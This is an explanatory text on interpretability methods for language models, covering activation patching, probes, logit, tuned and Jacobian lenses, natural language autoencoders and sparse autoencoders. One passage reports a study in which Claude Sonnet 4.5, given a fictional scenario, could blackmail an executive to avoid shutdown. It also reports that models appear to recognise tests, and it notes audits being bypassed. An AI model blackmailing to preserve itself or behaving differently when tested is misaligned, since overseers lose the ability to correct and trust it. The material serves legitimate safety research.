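Patching can also locate the information behind a prediction. Suppose each word is one token, and a 32-layer model completes the clean prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and the corrupted prompt "The Space Needle is in" with "Seattle".

1. Run the clean prompt and save its hidden states. With the embeddings, there are 33 layers and 5 positions, which makes a grid of 165 cells.
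2. For both prompts, record D, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Seattle".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the state in one cell with the clean state for that cell. Let the later layers run as usual and record D.
4. Repeat this for every cell.

The effect of each patch is usually put on a common scale:

effect = (D_patched − D_corrupted) / (D_clean − D_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean result. If D is 4 for the clean prompt, −4 for the corrupted one and 2 after a patch, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75. The table shows four rows of such a grid, with invented numbers.

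| Patched state | The | Eiffel | Tower | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| After block 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| After block 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| After block 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The architecture alone determines some of these values. The state at "The" can't depend on later words, so it is the same in both runs. The embeddings of "is" and "in" are also the same, so patching any of these does nothing. After the last block, only the state at the final position affects the next token.

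The other values depend on the model. In this example, information about the landmark first gathers at "Tower", the earliest position where the whole name is available, and later moves to "in". The effects in a row don't have to add up to 1, because two cells can hold the same information or work only in combination. Patching corrupted states into the clean run instead tests whether the model needs a given state to produce "Paris".

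Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a version of this method that corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name. *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) applied it to GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The effect was largest at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a third wording. For a fact about Seattle, the peak moved from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples from a software demonstration, but they are evidence against treating the layer with the largest effect as the place where a model stores a fact.

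### One property, two probes

Interventions can lead to opposite conclusions about two probes for the same property. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trained two probes to predict the birth years of 8,000 people from layer 8 of Llama-2-7B. They fitted one with ordinary least squares, which minimises the prediction error, and the other with ridge regression, which also penalises large weights.

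To test the directions, they used prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They swapped the component along each probe's direction between two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s. If the model uses the direction, its predicted decade should move towards the other person's. They also trained a third direction specifically to produce this shift.

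| Direction | Probe's error, same people | Probe's error, new people | Error in decade after swap | Angle to trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.07 | 0.38 | 13.7 | 85° |
| Ridge regression | 0.25 | 0.28 | 7.1 | 26° |
| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | not given | 6.4 | 0° |

All the errors are averages of squared differences. The error in the decade was 13.7 both without a swap and with a swap along the least-squares direction, so that direction had no measurable effect even though birth year could be decoded along it. Swapping along the ridge direction roughly halved the error, which is good evidence that the model uses that direction, though not exclusively.

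The difference comes from how the probes treat directions in which the activations barely vary. Along each principal component i, the probe's weight is

wᵢ = cᵢ / (sᵢ + λ/n)

where cᵢ is the component's covariance with birth year, sᵢ is its variance, λ is the penalty and n is the number of examples. Least squares has λ = 0. Suppose one component has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001 that arose by chance. Least squares gives them weights of 0.25 and 10, so the nearly constant component dominates. The best ridge penalty in the study adds 1.25 to each denominator, which changes the weights to 0.19 and 0.0008.

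Testing on new people revealed the problem with the least-squares probe in Llama, but such tests can miss it. In a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process, the least-squares probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's error on new sequences, yet changing the states along the least-squares directions hardly affected the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the ridge penalty by the effect of interventions. As the penalty grows, the ridge direction approaches the direction of covariance with the target. For a yes-or-no property, this is the direction of the difference between the two group means, which may help explain why steering with that difference often works well.

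Other studies found directions or states that had only a limited effect on the model's output. Tiwari and colleagues tested a direction in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that separated true from false statements with an AUC of 0.98. Removing it at layer 20 flipped 18% of the model's answers, compared with under 1% for 16 random features from a sparse autoencoder. The model therefore used the direction, but most of its answers did not depend on it.

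In Lu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-14B Instruct chose the right paraphrase for only 58% of the "promised"-type sentences, although the best probe identified the right person in all of them. The model scored 79% when asked a direct question, so it can use the information but does not always do so. Steering a smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, along its probe's direction corrected none of its mistakes. This is weaker evidence that a model leaves information unused, because the smaller model's probe relied heavily on the verb.

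A state can also control what the model writes next while having little effect on the property a probe decodes from it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studied models that mention several possible answers while reasoning. It replaced the layer-20 state just before a model mentioned one candidate with the state from just before a different candidate. The swap greatly changed the upcoming mention, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a swap.

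### What interventions can get wrong

The same study shows why, when an intervention has no effect, it is necessary to check that the method works. The study first tried steering, and tested it at the position where the model gives its answer, where it should have worked. Steering changed none of the 400 answers, so the study drew no conclusion from the experiment.

Even a working intervention can leave the output unchanged if other positions or directions hold the same information, or if later layers compensate, as in the self-repair experiments described earlier. An unchanged output is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a property.

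Changing a state can also have a misleading effect if the model never produces the altered state. Suppose the first coordinate tracks a property but no later layer uses it, while the second is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. The base text has the state (−1, 0) and the source text has (1, 0). Replacing the base state's component along v = (0.71, 0.71) with the source state's component gives (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is now 1, although the model never used the property. Makelov and colleagues described this illusion in 2024.

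Emneby and colleagues limit the risk by copying only values that occur in a real source text, but this doesn't remove it, because the swap in the example also copies a real value. Directions trained to change the output are especially at risk, since training can find such unused pathways. The ridge direction was fitted only to predict birth years, so it is reassuring that it came within 26 degrees of the trained one.

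Whole-state patches can also create combinations of activations that the model doesn't normally produce. In a two-layer model tested in *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), one patch in 64 produced a prediction that matched neither input.

The result also depends on how the input is corrupted. The Eiffel Tower and the Space Needle are both landmarks in cities, so a state that represents only "the answer is a city" is the same in both runs, and patching it has an effect of 0 even if the model relies on it. Random noise would disrupt that information too, but it produces embeddings that don't correspond to any word. Researchers can compare several corruptions, or patch from unsuitable texts as a control, to see how much of an effect comes from the disturbance itself.

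### When directions form, and where to intervene

Difference-of-means directions usually come from the single layer where the two groups of texts are easiest to tell apart. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, instead calculated them at every layer of 35 models, for seven concepts including sentiment, negation and certainty. The separation between the groups often peaked at several layers, so using only the best layer can miss others where the concept also becomes easier to separate.

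The direction also changes. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), a companion study, found that the directions at the start and end of such a region had an average cosine similarity of 0.285, which corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. A direction estimated at one layer can therefore work poorly for steering at another.

A turn this large can happen without later layers erasing the original direction. The hidden state is a sum, so the difference of means at a layer is the sum of the differences that the embedding and the earlier layers contributed. If early layers contribute (1, 0) and later ones add (0, 3), the total is (1, 3). Its cosine similarity with the original direction is only 0.32, even though the original contribution is still there in full.

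The layers where a concept forms are also a poor guide to where an intervention will work. Henry predicted that removing a direction would be most effective in the middle of the region where it forms, but the results did not support this. In some models, removal worked about equally well at any layer. The paper's second version, from August 2026, withdrew some of the original claims.

Lu and colleagues compared the two locations by patching states between sentences. They counted how often a correct donor sentence fixed a wrong answer and subtracted how often a wrong donor did. In two models without instruction tuning, patching worked best at or next to the probe's best layer. In two instruction-tuned models, it worked best ten layers later, at layer 27 instead of 17 in Qwen3-14B. At that layer, patching produced a net gain of 19 percentage points for "promised"-type sentences but a net loss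 of 42 points for "told"-type ones. The study used only 24 sentences of each type, so the ten-layer gap needs testing on a larger set.

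## Can an intermediate activation be translated into words?

A probe can only find a property that someone has chosen and labelled in advance. Other methods turn a hidden state into words, so they can also bring up properties nobody thought to look for. The simplest of them, called lenses, replace all the layers after layer l with one fixed matrix M, then apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

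lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(M h))

Here h is the hidden state after layer l, W_U is the unembedding, and M is a d-by-d matrix. The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary, and researchers read the highest-scoring tokens. The best-known lenses differ mainly in M.

| Lens | Matrix M | Where M comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | Identity | Nothing to fit |
| Tuned lens (2023) | Fitted map, plus a constant vector | Training to match the model's final predictions |
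| Jacobian lens (2026) | Average Jacobian | Derivatives averaged over 1,000 prompts |

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It applies the unembedding to an intermediate state, as if the remaining layers did nothing. Several studies in earlier sections used this method.

The logit lens works well near the end of the network, where few updates remain. In earlier layers, the model may hold information along directions that later layers will change. Suppose the unembedding has the vectors (1, 0) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome", and the remaining layers swap the two coordinates. From the state (0, 2), the model then predicts "Paris", but the logit lens scores "Rome" higher. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers, favours certain tokens, and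 fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which fits a separate map for each layer. Training adjusts each map to bring the lens's scores as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In the example, the map would swap the coordinates after training.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It uses the Jacobian that describes how a small change in the state at position t changes the final state at the same or a later position t′:

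J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the researchers stopped one block before the end because the last block sometimes added noise.

For each prompt, the calculation takes one forward pass and d backward passes to compute the derivatives, where d is the model's width. A model of width 4,096 would need about 4.1 million backward passes for 1,000 prompts, though researchers run them in batches and only once per model. In the tests by Gurnee and colleagues, 10 prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two.

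### Why averaging matters

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. That information leads the model to output "8", so a Jacobian computed from this prompt alone would connect the spider direction with "8", even though the state represents a spider.

Suppose moving one unit along that direction raises the logit of "8" by 4 on this prompt and leaves "spider" unchanged. In 99 other contexts, it raises "spider" by 0.5 and leaves "8" unchanged. Across all 100 contexts, the average effect is 0.04 on "8" and about 0.5 on "spider", so the lens ranks "spider" higher. Averaging separates a direction's usual effect on what the model says from its effect in one context. The average also includes effects at later positions, so the word doesn't have to be the next one the model says.

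Averaging also hides some directions. If a direction raises a word's logit by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* cites an analysis showing that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across positions and contexts. A direction missing from the readout may still strongly affect the output for a particular prompt.

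### Why the tuned lens can skip steps

The tuned lens learns to use any information that helps predict the final output, even if the model itself doesn't use that information. Suppose the state at the current position has a coordinate s that is 1 or −1 equally often. An earlier token's state has a coordinate r that equals s in 90% of texts and −s in the rest. Later layers copy r into the final state and ignore s. The best linear prediction of the final value from s is 0.8s, so a fitted map would use s. The Jacobian of the final value with respect to s is zero, because changing s would not change that value.

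For the same reason, a tuned lens can output an answer before the model has computed it. On one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, whereas the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens's matrix was almost the identity. The lens's advantage over the logit lens at predicting the output came from the constant vector, which is the same for every text.

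Fitted maps and averaged Jacobians are nevertheless closely related. For a normally distributed vector x with covariance Σ and a smooth function g, Stein's lemma gives

average gradient of g(x) = Σ⁻¹ · covariance of x and g(x)

The right-hand side is the least-squares fit of g to x. So if activations were normally distributed and the final state depended only on the current one, the average Jacobian would equal the best linear map. Neither condition holds in a transformer. In the example with r and s, the final state depends on another position. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) studies how well the average Jacobian approximates the optimal readout when the model is nonlinear and its activations aren't normally distributed.

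To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The J-lens ranked these concepts highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions and larger on other sets, such as those involving translation or rhyme. The tuned lens came last, although it predicted the model's next token best at every depth, while the J-lens predicted it worst through most of the network. The same team invented the J-lens and chose these tests, which measure how well a lens finds the kind of content the J-lens was designed to find.

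### Where the readouts make sense

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave coherent words between about layers 38 and 92, equivalent to blocks 12 to 29 of a 32-layer model. In earlier layers, the top tokens looked like noise and changed from one position to the next. Within this range, the same concepts often stayed near the top over several positions. In later layers, the readout switched to the token the model was about to produce.

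The noise in early layers could mean that these layers contain no such concepts or that the J-lens can't read them. One experiment that didn't use the lens points to a real change in the activations around layer 38. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's embedding with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. In early layers, the resulting state moved smoothly from one country to the other as the weights changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country until the weights crossed a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other.

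Other evidence suggests that the method causes part of the noise. *U-Space* (2026) describes the R-lens, a variant by Blank and colleagues that limits the build-up of errors in the backward pass and gives cleaner readings of earlier layers. The earliest readable layer may therefore depend on the lens as well as the model.

### The J-space

Multiplying W_U by J gives one direction per vocabulary token, called a J-lens vector. A model has many more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors can combine to give any hidden state. Describing a state this way is therefore informative only if the number of vectors is limited.

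Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points formed by combining at most k J-lens vectors with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less because, after about 25 vectors, adding another typically improved the approximation no more than adding a random direction would.

For example, suppose a model of width 2 has J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), and k is 1. The J-space consists of three rays starting at the origin. The nearest point on these rays to the state (3, 1) is (3, 0), which is the state's J-space component, and the remainder is (0, 1). With k = 2, a combination of (1, 0) and (0, 1) would reproduce the state exactly, so the size of the J-space depends on k.

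In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space component accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations, after subtracting what the same number of random directions explained. A few words from the J-lens therefore cannot capture most of the variation in a hidden state. But a small share of the variance can have a large effect on the output, as the encoding-probe example in the previous section showed.

### Swapping concepts

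To test whether the J-lens vectors affect what the model does, the researchers swapped one concept for another. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two concepts' vectors, V⁺ its pseudoinverse and σ the operation that exchanges two numbers, then

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

With the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the swap turns the state (3, 1, 5) into (1, 3, 5). Everything outside the two directions stays the same. On the question about the animal that spins webs, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

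In a larger test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. The swap counted as a success if the new item entered the model's five most likely outputs. To see whether the J-space mattered more than other directions, the researchers also made a concept vector without the lens, by recording the state just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split this vector into its J-space component, which typically accounted for 6 to 7% of its variance, and the rest.

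A similar test used questions with an unstated intermediate step, like the spider question. Here a swap counted as a success only if the answer that matched the new concept became the most likely output.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component of a separately made vector | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of that vector | 5% | 28% |
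| The rest, with the relevant J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The 88% result is the least surprising because the lens finds directions by their effect on output words. The two-step questions are a stronger test because the concept is not the answer. Holding the J-lens coordinates at their original values removed most of the effect of the remaining directions, so those directions seem to work largely by changing the J-space in later layers.

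In the naming test, the researchers rescaled all changes to the same length, but the rest of a concept vector is normally almost four times as long as the J-space component. The 59% and 5% therefore measure the effects of equally long changes, not how much each part contributes in an ordinary forward pass.

The J-space also isn't necessary for everything the model does with a concept. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, the model named French as the language and gave a French author when asked for a famous one, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position over a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but barely affected multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification. The researchers compare this division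 to theories of conscious access in humans, but take no position on whether language models have subjective experience.

### Single tokens and other limits

The J-lens can only name concepts that have their own token. "Blackmail" appears as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", and a reader has to guess the rest. The lens also lists words without the relations between them. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which is a property of which. Some readouts make no sense, even in the middle layers.

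Gurnee and colleagues tried to extend the J-lens to longer words with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that would naturally continue with the word, then averaged the model's states just before it. They subtracted the average over all words and multiplied by the inverse covariance of the states, with a small ridge penalty. By Stein's lemma, the result approximates a J-lens vector under idealised conditions. The template lens read words of one to four tokens about equally well, whereas the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. But like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skipped ahead to the answer. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also addresses the J-lens's difficulty with longer words, starting from the same J-lens formula.

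Other groups have fitted the J-lens to open models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a lens fitted to the base version of Olmo-3-7B on 616 sequences and applied it to later versions of the model without refitting. It warns that the readouts do not show that the model uses the information they contain. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) fitted a lens to 63 layers and adopted the range found in Sonnet 4.5, from 38 to 92% of depth. These studies show that the method can be applied to other models, but adopting the Sonnet 4.5 range does not test whether it holds elsewhere.

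Barez and colleagues see the J-lens vectors as more than a tool for reading states because the vectors are also useful for interventions. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. When the researchers removed the directions for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The information in those directions therefore affected the model's behaviour, although the model still declined to blackmail in most runs.

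### Training a model to describe activations

A language model can describe a hidden state in sentences, which avoids the single-token limit, but nobody has correct descriptions to train it on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead scored each description by how well a second model could recover the original state from it (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

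Their method uses two modified copies of the model whose activations they want to explain. The verbaliser receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding and writes a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector, using the model's layers up to the one under study and a final linear map with an offset. One training step works as follows:

1. Record hidden states at one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through the model, and scale them to length 1.
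2. Have the verbaliser write several descriptions of each state.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into a vector.
4. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the squared distance between this vector and the original state.
5. Use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions with small distances.

The researchers report the share of variance the reconstructions explain:

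share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of the states from their mean)

If the states' average squared distance from their mean is 0.5 and the average squared error is 0.15, the share is 70%.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code. Some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the texts that produced the activations. They also penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. The reconstructions explained 30 to 40% of the variance after the initial training and 60 to 80% after reinforcement learning.

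The researchers checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. The descriptions also became better at revealing facts the researchers already knew, such as a user's occupation, although some gains were small. On one classification test, accuracy with descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations rose only from 83% to 86%.

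### Fluent but false descriptions

The verbaliser's descriptions often contain false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, its output included the name of a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often right than names, quotations and other details. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens were also more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly level during training, even as reconstruction improved.

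Readers can make these checks only for statements about the input, by comparing them with the text. Descriptions can also include statements about what the model suspects or plans, which can't be checked this way. Even a true description might come from the verbaliser's own reasoning. The last hidden state almost always determines the whole prompt, as the previous section explained, so a capable enough verbaliser could work out things from it that the original model never did.

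*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared verbalising activations with reconstructing the input text from them and interpreting that text instead. On some tasks, the second method did about as well, even when the reconstructions were poor. A verbaliser's correct answer is therefore weak evidence that it extracted information from the activation that a reader could not infer from the text.

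Asking a verbaliser specific questions can make the problem worse because the questions suggest answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about activations and found that rewording a question could change scores by 10%. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which aims to reduce false descriptions, likewise gives its model no question.

Interventions provide better evidence for some descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a couplet, which would end in "rabbit", the verbaliser mentioned that word. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, made vectors from the original and edited versions, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's state. "Rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The intervention succeeded only about half the time,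 and some completions were incoherent. Replacing the state with the vector made from the edited description had no effect.

The descriptions have also led researchers to causes of model behavior that they could check independently. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. Descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian long before the reply, as if the user were a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some with the prompt translated into English but the reply left in its original language.

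Suspicions about being tested are harder to check because nobody can observe them directly. In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of Opus 4.6's transcripts had at least one description that referred to a test. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was being tested. Making prompts more realistic generally lowered the rate, as one would expect if the descriptions track something real. But the researchers examined 50 tokens per transcript and counted any transcript with a single mention, so the percentages don't measure how strongly the model represents a test.

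The method also takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would require generating about 5 million tokens. A J-lens requires only one matrix multiplication per state, plus the unembedding.

### Generating text that activates a direction

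Another way to explain a direction is to find text that activates it. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a language model to write such text. The generator receives a direction v and produces a text x. An unmodified copy of the model under study then reads x, and the score is the highest cosine similarity between v and any of its hidden states at the chosen layer:

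score(v, x) = max over positions t of cos(v, h(t))

The generator first learns from pairs of directions and matching texts, then from reinforcement learning with this score as its reward. Anyone can check a result by running the original model on the generated text. Results from a natural language autoencoder can't be checked this way, because its score comes from a reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser.

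The researchers tested this method on layer 42 of the open model Qwen3.6-27B, subtracting the average activation before measuring similarity. For hidden states from new texts, one generated text reached an average similarity of 0.80, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best match from a search through 10 million tokens of existing text reached only 0.60.

They also compared methods on directions that stood for known concepts, with an AI judge choosing among ten possible concepts. On prompts with an unstated topic or intermediate step, a method succeeded if the right word appeared anywhere in its output.

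| Method | Concept behind a direction | Unstated topic | Unstated step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generator | 95.8% | 28.4% | 50.0% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 48.0% | 81.5% |
| J-lens, layer 42 | 85.3% | 10.8% | 20.7% |
| J-lens, eight layers combined | not given | 15.7% | 41.3% |
| Search of existing text | 61.4% | 8.8% | 31.5% |

The word count favours methods that produce more text. The autoencoder's descriptions were about four times as long as the generated texts, and the J-lens had only ten tokens per layer. When a judge also had to reject unrelated topics, the autoencoder still led on unstated steps, but its lead on unstated topics was no longer statistically significant. The J-lens results show that a reader can miss a lot by looking at only one layer.

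A forward pass confirms that a text activates a direction, but not that the direction represents every detail in the text. One original passage described a woman whose letters stopped coming after a telegram. The generated text mentioned the war, which the passage did not state, but it also added a coat in a closet and tea going cold. A reader who correctly inferred the war from the generated text might also wrongly infer the coat.

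The generated texts can also be too similar to one another. De Schamphelaere and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of features from a sparse autoencoder, a method that breaks activations into many learned directions. Descriptions based on generated texts matched only 38% of new passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for descriptions based on existing text. For 6.5% of the features, none of 64 generated texts activated them strongly enough. This failure was especially common for features that depend on position, such as being inside a list or table. A direction alone may not contain enough information to reconstruct the context it responds to.

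Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into text, when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the autoencoders' descriptions for themes rather than individual claims, and suggest testing the resulting hypotheses with other methods. Gurnee and colleagues consider the J-lens useful for such audits but not sufficient on its own, because well-practised bad behaviour might bypass the J-space.

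### How much of the stream affects the next token

All these methods turn only part of a hidden state into words. A related question is how much of the state directly affects the model's own next word. For a choice between two tokens, the answer is a single direction. If their unembedding vectors are u_A and u_B, and h is the final state after normalisation, the difference between their logits is

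(u_A − u_B) · h

Changing the activation in a direction perpendicular to u_A − u_B does not change the difference between the scores of A and B. A choice among 20 candidates depends on at most 19 directions, however wide the model is.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured this in eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The study divides each hidden state into four perpendicular parts:

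- the projection onto the unembedding vector of the token the model goes on to predict
- the directions in which the remaining states vary most across prompts
- the directions with the next most variance
- everything else

For prompts with a simple one-token answer, the first three parts together had fewer than 20 effective dimensions, measured by the participation ratio. This number did not grow with the model's width, so nearly all the extra dimensions in wider models went into the remainder.

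The number is small partly because the method allows at most 12 directions in each of the two high-variance groups. Activations also use more dimensions when the prompts are more varied. The two groups contain the directions that vary most after the prediction direction is removed, which may not be the ones that affect the logits most. The prediction direction is nearly perpendicular to the main directions of variance, so a PCA of the activations could easily miss it.

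Interventions are stronger evidence for the division than the dimension count is. When Guda disturbed the directions with the most variance, the output changed immediately and the model often switched to a different kind of task. Disturbing the next group changed the output several tokens later and usually preserved the task. Generation also depended on the remaining directions at every step, even though each one has little direct effect on the next token.

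The model therefore uses at least some of the remainder. Later layers can turn its contents into a prediction, and attention can carry them to later positions. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens can read the spider direction, but that direction could still lie almost entirely in the remainder because the next token is "8". Disturbing thousands of directions together shows that some of them matter, but not how many the model needs or what each one does.

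## Into what parts should an activation be divided?

A hidden state is exactly the sum of what the embedding, the attention heads and the neurons added to it, but these parts may not match the properties people use to describe text. Since about 2022, much interpretability research has looked for another division, in which each part represents one feature, such as "this passage is in French" or "this word is a surname". This work starts from two hypotheses about how models store features.

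### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis holds that features correspond to directions in activation space. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ, and a state in which the features have the values x₁, x₂, … is

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

A model can use many nonlinear layers to work out that a text is sarcastic, as long as it stores the result linearly, as a multiple of one vector. This format is convenient for later layers, which begin by multiplying the stream by a weight matrix and can therefore read a feature with a single dot product. The success of linear probes and steering vectors also suggests that most features have a direction.

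Under the superposition hypothesis, a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular and the features interfere with one another. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) and the values 2 and 3. The activation is (2, 0) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 2.4). Its dot product with the first direction is 3.8 instead of 2, because the second feature adds 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

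### Why sparsity matters

Interference is much weaker in high dimensions. The cosine similarity between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. If 100 features with random directions are active, each with a value of 1, the activation's dot product with any one of those directions is 1 plus 99 errors of about 0.016 with random signs. The sum of such errors grows with the square root of their number, so it is typically about 0.16, and the feature's value can still be read clearly.

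The size of the interference depends on how many features are active at once, and hardly at all on how many the model stores. But storing more features creates more chances for false alarms, because any inactive feature can be wrongly counted as present. The table is for a million stored features, with a feature counted as present if its dot product exceeds 0.5.

| Active features | Typical interference | False alarms | Active features missed |
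|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.16 | about 700 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | about 160,000 | about 160 |

With 100 features active, a threshold of 0.8 would remove nearly all the false alarms but miss about 10 of those features. Superposition is therefore practical only if features are sparse, meaning that each one is inactive on most tokens. A trained model can do somewhat better than these figures, because training can adjust the directions so that features that often occur together are further apart.

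Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to compress a list of features x into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and the loss weighted errors on some features more heavily than on others. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, networks trained on features that were always active stored the five with the highest weights and dropped the rest, much as PCA would. As the features became sparser, the networks stored more of them, at first in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. Networks without the ReLU never stored more than five.

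An example with five features in two dimensions shows what the ReLU contributes. The feature directions are 72 degrees apart around a circle, and every entry of b is −0.31. If only the first feature is active, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Adding b and applying the ReLU leaves 0.69 for the first feature and 0 for the others. If the first and third features are both active, the dot products are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5 and −0.5. The output is then 0.31 for the second feature, which is inactive, and 0 for the others, including the two active ones.

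These networks show that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how far their results extend to real models.

### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer's states are sparse sums of unknown directions, it should be possible to find the directions from enough recorded states. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that attempts this without labels. Researchers leave the language model unchanged, record its hidden states at one layer over a large collection of text, and train the SAE to reproduce them. An encoder turns each state h into a list of feature activations f, and a decoder turns the list into an approximate state ĥ:

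f = ReLU(W_enc (h − b) + c)

ĥ = W_dec f + b

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training usually fixes the columns' length at 1, because longer columns would allow smaller activations and make the penalty ineffective. The penalty λ keeps most activations at zero, but it also makes the others too small. If a lone feature has a true value of 3 and λ is 0.4, the loss is 1.20 at an activation of 3 but 1.16 at 2.8. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

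The list f is much longer than the state. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses existing SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B that are eight times as wide as the hidden state, with 32,768 features per layer. To name a feature, researchers usually read the texts that activate it most, or have a language model describe what those texts have in common.

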